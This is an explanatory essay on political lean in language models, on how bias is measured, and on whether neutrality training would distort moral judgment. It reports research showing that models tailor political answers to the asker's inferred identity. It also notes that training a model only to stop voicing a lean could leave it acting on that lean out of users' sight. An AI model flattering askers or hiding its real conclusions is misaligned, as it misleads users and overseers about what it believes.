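# Whether removing political bias from an AI model would distort its moral judgment

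## Political lean, neutrality training and reflective moral judgment

Language models are the computer programs that write the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. On political questions, many of them give answers that tilt towards one side. A political lean is a measured tilt of this kind, whether or not it is a fault. Its size depends on the test. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) found almost only left-leaning arguments in the answers of the model behind ChatGPT, while *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) placed most models near the centre of Swedish politics.

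Some governments and developers want the lean removed. A July 2025 US executive order bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that put ideology before accuracy (Fortune, 2025), and some developers now train their models to be even-handed. A neutrality intervention is any change to a model's training, instructions or internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) that is intended to remove or hide a political lean.

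Many political questions are also moral ones. Political parties disagree about what a country owes to refugees, how harshly courts should punish and whether farm animals need more protection, and on each question some reasons are better than others. Trying to change a model's politics may therefore change its moral judgment too. Some people fear that developers would mistake sound moral conclusions for partisanship. Others think the model's political lean is the opinion of one educated class, and that the model would judge better without it.

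### How a model acquires a lean

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a very large body of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjust its internal numbers to make each actual next word slightly more probable. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives, so if it is given the opening of a newspaper editorial, it produces more of the editorial. If more writers in the training text favour a policy than oppose it, continuations that favour the policy become more probable, and the model can acquire a political lean that nobody intended.

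Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate example conversations. Then people, or other models, compare alternative answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Often a separate reward model, trained on such comparisons, scores the answers. A political lean can come from the people who write the examples, the people who grade the answers, or the guidelines that both follow.

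Researchers disagree about which stage of training matters more. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three families of open models and used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side, but among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. In two post-training datasets, the ratios were 6.28 and 4.46 to one. The researchers also tested the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and compared the answers with the training data on eight policy issues. The average correlation was 0.88. In the one family with data for every stage, the correlation was about 0.91 in the base model and rose only to 0.96 after the first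 step of post-training, which suggests that the lean was largely in place before post-training. Eight issues are a small sample, however, and Ceron and colleagues note that a correlation does not show what changing the data would do.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about national loyalties. They described clashes between two countries to seven base models and their post-trained versions, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, the three Western models moved against China and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The largest shift was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Seven models are too few for the count alone to rule out chance, and Bladon and Bent accept that a base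 model may hold preferences that their multiple-choice question did not reveal.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns left-right lean and the other concerns countries. Base models also answer questions so erratically that a real lean can go undetected. Pretraining probably produces much of the left-right lean in a weak form, which post-training strengthens and sometimes redirects. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) is consistent with this. It found that post-training had small or moderate effects on most political questions but reversed the direction on a few, such as stay-at-home parenting. The two stages are also not independent, because developers build the reward models used in post-training from pretrained models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in the values that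 reward models favor to the pretrained models they were built from.

Neutrality training uses post-training methods. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude by rewarding answers that come closer to a written list of even-handed traits. It also adds instructions to the system prompt, a text that the model receives before a conversation begins. In April 2026 Anthropic described the aim as giving different political viewpoints equal depth and rigour. Unlike the instructions, the training changes the model's internal numbers, which also produce all its other answers.

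### Reflective moral judgment

Assessing whether an intervention makes moral judgment worse requires an account of good moral judgment. The account most used in moral and political philosophy is the philosopher John Rawls's reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method begins with considered judgments, the moral views a person holds while reasonably well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person looks for general principles that would explain those judgments and, where the two conflict, revises one or the other until they fit. In a more demanding version, wide reflective equilibrium, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant scientific findings.

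Suppose a woman believes that nobody should ever cause an animal pain. She also believes that cockfighting, which her whole village enjoys, is harmless fun. Cockfighting violates her principle. She would never let anyone kick a dog, and she looks for a relevant difference between a dog and a cock but finds none, so she gives up her judgment about cockfighting. Later she watches a vet set a dog's broken leg. It hurts the dog, but she is certain that the vet is doing the right thing. This time she keeps her judgment and changes her principle to say that nobody should cause an animal pain without a good enough reason.

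A reflective moral judgment is one that survives this kind of checking. It can differ from what most people think, as her view now differs from her village's, and it need not be politically centrist. It can also end up far from where it started. Rawls began from convictions such as the wrongness of religious intolerance and racial discrimination, but he called even these "provisional fixed points".

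The method does not guarantee the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can meet every condition for a considered judgment and still be confidently and badly wrong. A principle also has no influence until the person's own judgments agree with it, so the result depends partly on the starting judgments. These come from upbringing and experience in a person and from training in a language model, which is why the origin of the model's political lean matters to both sides of the dispute.

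It is uncertain how far models reflect in Rawls's sense. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of research on the subject, describes a 2024 experiment in which Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete cases. The models were about as consistent as people within each questionnaire, but their abstract values accounted for only 1 to 10% of the variation in their verdicts on cases, compared with 17 to 38% in people. Both models are long out of date, so the figures are only of historical interest, but Nunes and colleagues were right to test whether principles and verdicts constrain each other.

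### What a model represents, concludes and says

A neutrality intervention could change what a model represents, what it concludes, or what it says. A model represents the information that its internal activations encode, for instance that a passage concerns abortion or that conservatives would reject it. Its conclusion is the answer it reaches when it works through a question, and what it says is the answer the user receives. Researchers can look for a change in each of these places, and the terms do not imply that the model has a mind.

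Suppose a model reasons its way to the conclusion that courts should give shorter sentences for drug possession. An instruction to keep political opinions out of the reply might leave that reasoning unchanged and only replace the stated conclusion with a summary of both sides. Training might go further and change the reasoning itself so that it favors neither side. A deeper change might damage the internal distinctions the model reasons with, and it would then weigh arguments badly even in a private exercise unrelated to politics.

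Research on racial bias suggests that these layers can differ. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found little prejudice when a prompt named a person's race but substantial bias when the prompt only hinted at it through African American English. The effect was strongest in models trained on human feedback. A 2025 study found that additional preference training reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias. A model's moral reasoning can also differ from the explanation it gives afterwards. Samway and colleagues (2025), whose work MINT Lab also reviews, gave more than 50 models variants of the trolley problem, a dilemma about sacrificing some people to save others. The models appealed more to duties when reasoning before a verdict and more to consequences when explaining it afterwards.

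If developers want a model to act on its own concept of goodness, it matters a great deal whether neutrality training changes only what the model says or also what it concludes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls for a model that is genuinely ethical, takes moral intuitions seriously as data and treats ethics as a subject still open to inquiry. It ranks human oversight above the model's ethics for now, but within that limit it favours good judgment over fixed rules. It also calls for the model to be fair across the political spectrum and to avoid unsolicited political opinions, as a professional dealing with the public would. These aims are compatible so long as the restraint applies only to what the model says. But a model that carries out long tasks makes many choices on which nobody has asked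 its opinion, and those choices depend on what it concludes, so neutrality training that changes its conclusions would also change its conduct. The document warns that training a narrow behaviour often has broad effects, and a model trained to find contested questions evenly balanced might carry the habit into cases where one answer is clearly better. Training a model only to stop voicing its lean is also risky, because if the lean is a mistake, the model may go on acting on it while users can no longer see it in what the model says.

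### The distortion argument

The case against neutrality interventions has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of a model's political lean has better moral reasons behind it than the midpoint between the political sides has.
2. Neutrality interventions cannot tell this well-supported part from the rest of the lean.
3. They change what the model concludes, and not only what it says.
4. So they make the model's moral judgment worse.

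Premise (1) requires that the midpoint is sometimes wrong, but not that the left, or any side, is right in general. It is hard to deny that the midpoint is sometimes wrong, because it moves whenever a party moves. If one party came out against religious toleration, the midpoint would become partial toleration, though no new reason for it had appeared. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) similarly argues that moderate opinions are political positions too, so no point on the spectrum is neutral. Premise (1) also needs evidence that actual models' lean falls on issues where the midpoint is wrong.

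*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) makes the closest published argument to this one. Developers train models to be harmless and honest, and Hagendorff argues that these aims agree with left-wing principles more than with right-wing ones. On this view, successful training produces a left lean, and efforts to correct it lend legitimacy to "morally regressive positions". Hagendorff relies partly on studies that link left-leaning governments with lower inequality and better public health, but a conservative could accept all of those studies and still give more weight to loyalty, authority or tradition. Hagendorff grants that developers' guidelines leave such values out. This weakens the argument, because a model trained on a list of values that omits one side's will lean towards the other side whether or not reflection would support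 the result.

Premise (2) is strongest against an intervention that rewards balance itself, because a balance score measures which side an answer favours, not how good its reasons are. It is weaker where developers make exceptions. Askell and colleagues ask for multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so the model can still present a settled matter as settled. But consensus depends on how many people agree, and the disputed part of the lean consists mostly of views on which people disagree.

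Premise (3) is a matter for experiment, and the answer may differ between an instruction and a round of training.

The three premises are not enough to establish (4). Suppose a model has a political lean on ten questions, and its view is better than the midpoint on three and worse on seven. Moving all ten answers to the midpoint would worsen three and improve seven. A defender of (4) must also show that the well-supported part of the lean is large or important enough to outweigh the errors that come with it.

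### The opposite argument

The case for removing the lean starts from where it came from:

1. A model's political lean comes from the people who wrote its training text and graded its answers.
2. Those people's opinions differ from other people's because of education, occupation and nationality, and not because they have reflected better.
3. Removing an influence that has nothing to do with moral reasons improves moral judgment.
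4. So removing the lean improves the model's moral judgment.

The data from Ceron and colleagues fit premise (1) but cannot prove it. Bladon and Bent's results give some support to premise (2), at least for foreign affairs. Post-training moved Alibaba's model towards China and moved the models of Meta, Google and the French company Mistral away from it. It is hard to believe that careful thought about border incidents would produce both shifts.

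But an opinion's origin does not settle its merit. The woman in the village would have been just as right about cockfighting if she had picked up the view from a schoolteacher. Education may also expose people to arguments they would otherwise miss, in which case premise (2) separates schooling from reflection too sharply. Premise (3) has a different weakness, because removing one influence usually means replacing it with another, in this case the backgrounds of the people who define balance and grade for it.

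Each argument may be right about a different part of the lean. A trial in which the starting judgments differ would help to separate those parts. Reflective equilibrium allows initial views to be abandoned completely, so one could train models on text with different political mixtures and have each reason at length about the same cases. If they converged on the conclusions that now look like a lean, premise (2) of the opposite argument would be difficult to maintain. If each model's conclusions followed its mixture, a defender of the distortion argument would need moral reasons for premise (1) that don't come from the model's own verdicts.

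## When a political lean counts as a bias

People who argue for and against neutrality training disagree about which part of a model's political lean is an error. An answer can only be an error by some standard. In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) defines an objectionable bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A referee who favours one team is biased because referees ought to be impartial. A coin that lands on heads more often than tails is also biased, by the standard of a fair coin, but nobody blames the coin, so Kelly separates a critical sense of the word from an innocent one. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing the innocent sense.

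A departure must be systematic to count as a bias. *Bias*, a review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a basketball referee who randomly penalises the attacker for some collisions and the defender for others just like them. This referee is bad at the job but not biased. The reviewer adds a harder case, a referee who always blames the attacker, whichever team has the ball, even when the defender stepped into the way. Those calls depart systematically from the rules, so they are biased by Kelly's definition, yet most people would only call the referee incompetent. Kelly sees the same difficulty with people who keep making the same mistake in long division, and replies that a useful definition may differ from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

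We can easily resolve the difficulty for political bias by requiring that the departure favour one side. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked language models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. xAI's Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of them and Mistral Large on 83%. Voting no on nearly everything is poor judgment, but it is not a political bias, because each model rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

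The right norm also depends on the role. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) contrasts a parent, who would seem callous if she gave her own child no priority, with a lifeguard, who owes everyone in the pool the same care. Similarly, a campaign wants one-sided text from a model that drafts its leaflets, but the same slant is a fault in a model that explains an election to schoolchildren.

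### Four norms for a political answer

In Schaul's 2026 test of chatbots for the Washington Post, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty. The Decoder's report on the test, *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, notes that a majority of Americans has supported the death penalty for decades. Both answers were biased if the norm is the median US opinion, but the median depends on the population. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique of the test on the forum LessWrong, notes that in most English-speaking countries even conservatives accept public health insurance for all, so an answer in favour of it that counts as left-wing in Houston would be unremarkable in Toronto.

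Bias can also be measured from the midpoint between two parties. If one party supports the death penalty and the other opposes it, a model at the midpoint is undecided, which puts it to the left of the median American, who supports it. The midpoint can also move. Before Donald Trump, most Republicans cited the evidence that tariffs do harm, but the party has since shifted towards tariffs and the midpoint has shifted with it. A model that has cited that evidence throughout is now further to the left of the midpoint, though its answer is the same.

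Equal treatment is a norm about procedure. Kelly thinks many biases are failures to treat like cases alike, as when a college holds equally qualified applicants to different standards. A model meets this norm if it writes as good an essay for the death penalty as against it, whatever view it would give if asked. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that the cases must be alike in relevant ways. A judge who convicts on overwhelming evidence and acquits on weak evidence treats defendants differently but is not biased. So anyone applying the norm to two political positions must first decide whether a difference in the strength of the arguments is relevant.

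If the norm is the best-supported answer, a political lean counts as a bias only when it departs from that answer. If the reasons against the death penalty are stronger, a model that argues against it is unbiased on that question, while a model that always moves to the midpoint is biased. This is the norm that matters for moral judgment, but it is also the hardest to apply, because people who disagree about the death penalty also disagree about which answer has the best support.

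### What each method measures

Many researchers give a model a political questionnaire and force it to choose one of the listed answers. The Political Compass Test, a popular website, has 62 propositions and four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It converts the answers into a position on an economic axis and a social one. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) warns that the test is not a scientifically validated instrument and that its scoring criteria are not public. A score left of zero therefore means that the model is to the left of a midpoint the website's makers chose.

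Other researchers define the centre by the views of real people. Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice service, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house, treating the average member as the centre. The models clustered tightly to the left of that average, closest to the Green Liberals and the Centre party.

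A model can favour one side's policies without sharing that side's moral outlook. In *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues gave models a questionnaire about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, five moral concerns that American liberals and conservatives weigh differently. The models' answers differed from people's in both directions and did not consistently tilt towards the liberal or the conservative pattern.

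Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, compared six models with ordinary voters on 1,540 questions from Pew Research Center polls. For each question, they calculated how far a model's answers would have to shift along the scale to match those of Democrats and those of Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63% of all questions and on 75 to 82% of the 293 that divided the parties most. This measure implies that a neutral model would be closer to each party on half the questions. But a model that always gave the best-supported answer would score 50% only by coincidence, because pollsters choose the questions and one party may be right on more of them than the other.

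A model can also be close to the political midpoint on average but far from it on most questions. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compared 31 models with US legislators, judges and voters. It found that the models' overall lean was small only because extreme views on some topics offset extreme views on others.

Political slant can be measured without a questionnaire by asking readers to rate a model's answers. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and showed them in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments of their slant. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that readers saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning.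 Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and the models of Elon Musk's xAI had the second strongest.

The norm here is what readers regard as neutral. Democrats also perceived the slant, so it is unlikely to be only a partisan complaint. But a rating doesn't show whether readers saw slant in an answer's conclusion or in what it left out. Readers rated one answer from an Alibaba model as left-leaning because it called for an end to the death penalty and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. Leaving out serious considerations is a fault even if the conclusion is right. Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral and be incorrect, or be correct and seem slanted. The researchers chose mostly questions about values, so readers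 were less likely to mistake plain facts for slant, but some answers to those questions are still better supported than others. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) uses a related norm, whether people on each side approve of an answer.

The Post used a free-answer test, in which models answer in their own words, and classified each answer by whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder reports that 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers. There were about 30 questions, so each answer changes a model's score by roughly three points. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour when asked whether the US should use its military to conquer new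 territory. That answer improved its score for balance, though it's hard to see why a good adviser would need to argue for conquest.

AI companies measure political bias against their own norms. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with answers scored for five kinds of bias, including personal opinions and one-sided coverage. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* explains that the standard came from the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models. So when OpenAI reported 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models (Axios, *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025), it meant that GPT-5 followed OpenAI's rules more closely. Anthropic's 2025 test took equal treatment as its norm and scored pairs of answers for even-handedness. eWeek's *Anthropic* lists scores of 94% for Claude Sonnet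 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

Even researchers who agree on a norm may apply it differently. Anthropic used a Claude model as the grader and checked some of the results with GPT-5. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4, and that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. An AI grader can also misplace the political centre. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A grader with the same tendency would label a neutral answer left-leaning.

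### Whether the tests create the lean

Critics have long objected that forcing a model to choose an answer produces part of the lean being measured. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test without ordering them to pick an option. Even the most compliant model failed to give a usable answer about a quarter of the time, and several almost never gave one. In a sample of the unusable answers, 95% included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. Röttger and colleagues argue that a choice a model makes only under orders is poor evidence that it holds a view.

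Two of the models then answered in their own words, but still had to take a clear stance. On about one proposition in three, a model that had mostly agreed when choosing from a list now mostly disagreed. Most of the changes on economic questions were from left to right. Small changes in wording mattered too. Asking GPT-3.5 for its opinion of a proposition, rather than how it perceived it, moved it further on the compass than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Yet both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording of the multiple-choice test.

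Those models are now obsolete, but later work also suggests that the direction of the lean is more reliable than its size. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 14 languages. Language, wording and answer format all affected the results, but the larger models usually scored as left-libertarian under the standard set-up. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) compared four methods: orientation tests, policy recommendations, the tone of comments about politicians, and the similarity of a model's phrases to those of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. Chatbots leaned left on average by all four. Rozado acknowledges a flaw in the phrase comparison. Democrats' favourite phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English, so a model that writes everyday English could score as a Democrat.

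Not every change can be blamed on forced choice, and free answers won't necessarily show a smaller lean. *GYROval* (2026), a review of research on how answer formats affect models' expressed values, describes conflicting results. In one study, the choices became almost random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, the cultural differences between answers grew when the researchers removed the fixed options.

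Free-answer tests also produce artefacts. The Post told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a 9th-grade level, and not to give "the essay" a title. The critique on LessWrong repeated the test, removing these constraints in stages, and then dropped the questions about fringe positions. It counted a question as live only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments.

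| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated with the Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The Post's instructions evidently produced much of the one-sidedness. A 30-word answer has little room for a second argument, and an essay usually defends a thesis. But including both sides is an easy standard to meet, because a model can mention an argument only to dismiss it. When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 rescored the answers for any preference between the sides, the critique found a leftward preference in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. GPT-5.5's bias is therefore small by the first standard and large by the second. The scores depend on AI graders, though GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the Post's own labels in 178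 of 180 cases.

A model may also adapt its answer to whoever appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 500 most partisan survey questions with one added sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. The researchers also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no information about the asker, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. Most described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic.

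Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models usually lean left partly because they tailor their answers to an imagined academic. They point out that the models with the largest lean moved furthest to the right when answering the Republican. That is weak evidence, because there were only six models, and a model that starts further left has further to move to reach any given point on the right. The shift itself is hard to dismiss, however, and it shows why being neutral on average is a different standard from giving everyone the same answer. A model that told Democrats and Republicans what each wanted to hear could average exactly at the midpoint. It would still answer the same question differently for different people, and at least one group would not hear the best-supported answer.

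The Swiss referendums also cast doubt on questionnaires. On the questionnaire, the eight leading models in the comparison agreed with the Social Democrats more than with the Centre party, by 4 percentage points. In the referendums, where they read an official summary of a real proposal and voted yes or no, they agreed more with the Centre party, by 22 points. The models had to choose an answer in both tests, so forced choice alone cannot explain the difference. Barmettler concludes that a lean on abstract questions does not predict a model's choices on concrete ones.

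That may be right, and it would matter for models that make decisions on people's behalf. But some of the results may have been in the models' training text. The votes took place between March 2021 and March 2026, and GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side in 97.9% of them. A model that had learned the outcomes would tend to agree with whichever parties usually win. Testing the models on referendums that have not yet taken place would rule this out.

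### An illustration with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, political positions run from -1 on the right to +1 on the left, and one position on each question has the best support. The model's measured position on every question is the best-supported position plus a leftward tilt of 0.3. A developer who sees only the measured positions could move every answer to 0, the midpoint, or subtract the model's average measured position, about 0.43, from every answer.

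| | Question A | Question B | Question C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported position | +0.6 | 0 | -0.2 |
| Measured position | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Error with no correction | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Error after moving every answer to 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Error after subtracting the average | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Moving every answer to 0 removes the error on question B and doubles it on question A. The average error falls slightly, from 0.3 to 0.27, but if large errors matter more than small ones, the model may be worse than before. Subtracting the average does better than moving every answer to 0 on A and C, but leaves a small error on all three questions. This is because the supported positions average 0.13 to the left, and the subtraction removes that lean along with the tilt.

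The comparison is possible only because the table includes the supported positions, which no political test measures. A test would give the developer only +0.9, +0.3 and +0.1, which are equally consistent with a model that has no tilt and is right on every question. For that model, subtracting the average would introduce an error of 0.43 on each answer. If the tilt is the same on every question, subtracting the average helps only when the tilt is larger than about 0.22, half the average measured position, and the developer cannot work out its size from the measured values. Real tilts probably also differ between questions, given the offsetting extremes in the comparison of 31 models with legislators, judges and voters. Subtracting the same number from every answer would not remove tilts that vary in this way.

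People fill in the missing row with their own opinions. Kelly observes that our views about who is biased on a topic depend on our views about the topic. An opponent of the death penalty will think the supported position is close to GPT-5.5's answer and see little tilt, while a supporter will see a large tilt in the same answer. Measuring GPT-5.5 more precisely would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about the death penalty.

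## Kinds of neutrality and what each does to a moral answer

People who disagree about a moral question may still agree that a chatbot should be neutral on it, but they may mean different things by "neutral". A neutral model could refuse to answer, list both sides, treat equivalent requests from opposing sides alike, match public opinion, or look for an answer both sides approve of. If a user asks, "Is it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat?", the reply depends on which of these the developer chose.

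### Why neutrality comes in degrees

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that an AI system cannot be completely neutral. Their philosophical argument is that every answer on a political topic takes some kind of position, and that the ideal of neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Silence isn't neutral either, because it helps whichever side is already stronger. Their technical argument is that people select and grade the text that models learn from, and models choose their words partly by chance, so even a model that was neutral on average would give some slanted answers.

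No answer is neutral by every standard, but a model may still meet one standard, such as giving the same answer to everyone who asks. Fisher and colleagues think approximate neutrality is worth having because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds and allows for uncertainty about which view is best. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". An answer about eating meat that gives both sides equal space but calls one of them sentimental is more neutral than one that argues for only one side, and less neutral than the same answer without that word. If neutrality comes in degrees, a developer can ask how much is worth having when more of it would make the model's answers less accurate.

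Neutrality can also concern either aims or effects. Rawls described neutrality of aims when he wrote that a neutral state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one view of life over another. A developer might make a model refuse all questions about farm animals without wanting to help the meat industry. The refusal would still help the industry, because most users who got no answer would keep eating as before. Fisher and colleagues point out that neither kind of neutrality is easy to verify, since outsiders cannot be sure what a developer intended and nobody can predict every effect of an answer.

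Neutral effects would also be a poor goal for a model that people consult on moral questions. If a user learns how most chickens live and stops buying chicken, the answer's effect favours one side, and the model could have prevented this only by withholding the information. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, published in May 2026, Jonathan Stray and colleagues call a machine that never persuades anyone "pathological", because it would have to hide the facts most likely to change a user's mind. They write that if one side has better arguments, those arguments should persuade.

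Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to a whole system and one to all the AI systems in use.

| Applies to | Approximation | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | A bare fact can look like an endorsement |
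| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable view | Weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| One answer | Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The biased content can still do harm |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and political topics alike | It cannot adapt to what a user needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own lean | It reinforces what users already believe |
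| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known leans | Users who know about a lean may still be influenced by it |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leans compete | Contradictory answers can confuse people |

Fisher and colleagues compare the eight approaches on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. None does well on all five, but uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on the user's control. Correctness is not one of the criteria, although they warn that representing every viewpoint may mean including lower-quality information.

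### One question under five kinds of neutrality

Suppose an unrestricted model concludes that eating factory-farmed meat is usually wrong, because the animals suffer badly and most buyers could easily eat something else. That conclusion may be mistaken. Different kinds of neutrality can affect it in quite different ways.

If the model refuses to answer, its conclusion may be unchanged, but the user hears neither the conclusion nor the reasons on either side. A user who was about to make a moral mistake gets no help in avoiding it. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models never to avoid a topic merely because it is controversial, and calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda" that endorses the status quo. If the topic is eating meat, the status quo is the user's current diet.

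Listing both sides is more useful because it gives the user material to reflect on. The user might read one paragraph about crowding, pain and pollution, and another about price, nutrition, tradition and the view that animals matter much less than people. But it is hard to decide how much space each side deserves. OpenAI's rule is to give attention in proportion to a position's "level of acceptance and evidential support", but these two measures conflict if most people eat factory-farmed meat and the stronger arguments are against it. Giving each side equal space avoids having to choose between the measures, but it can make a poor argument look as good as a strong one.

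Equal treatment requires a model to handle mirrored requests alike. For example, it should put as much effort into an essay arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong as into one arguing that it is acceptable. The model can still take a side, because answering "yes" to "Is it wrong?" and "no" to "Is it acceptable?" is consistent.

Equal treatment can still distort moral judgment if developers measure it badly. If the case against factory farming is stronger, honest essays for and against it will not be equally convincing, and a grader that rewards equal persuasiveness will teach the model to weaken the better essay. Rewarding equal effort would avoid this. Training may also go beyond equal treatment. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* notes that the answers Anthropic rewards can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional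 values and institutions". Respect for tradition is a moral value, not a procedure for treating both sides equally. A model that learned it might give more weight to the fact that people have eaten meat for millennia, even though factory farming is recent.

Treating users alike also matters. A model with reflective neutrality would tell a vegan that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong and tell a pig farmer that it is fine.

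A model that matches public opinion would give the majority's answer, so its verdict on eating meat could change at a border even if the animals lived in the same conditions on both sides. The model's own reasoning would have no influence, and under the same rule a model would once have defended slavery wherever most people accepted it. Public opinion can play a more modest part by informing the rules for how a model behaves. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. The company compared their views with its Model Spec and changed some rules where the two disagreed. If people want a chatbot to present both sides of the debate over eating meat, the model can do so without adopting their views on meat.

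A developer could also look for an answer that both meat-eaters and their critics approve of, even though they disagree about meat. Stray and colleagues have worked out this approach in detail.

### Maximum equal approval

For a question *x* and a possible answer *y*, let s₁(x, y) be the approval score from people on one side of the issue, and s₂(x, y) the score from people on the other side. The score can be the share who approve or the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1.

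An answer is on the Pareto frontier, written P(x), if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The answer with maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two scores:

y* = the answer y in P(x) that minimises |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

The following scores for the meat question are invented.

| Answer | Approval from people who think it is wrong | Approval from people who think it is acceptable | Gap |
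|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| It is wrong, but buying from better farms is a good start | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Both sides, with no verdict | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| It is acceptable | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

The refusal has as small a gap as the answer that lists both sides, but it is not on the frontier because both groups prefer that answer. The other four answers are on the frontier, and listing both sides has the smallest gap among them, so it has maximum equal approval.

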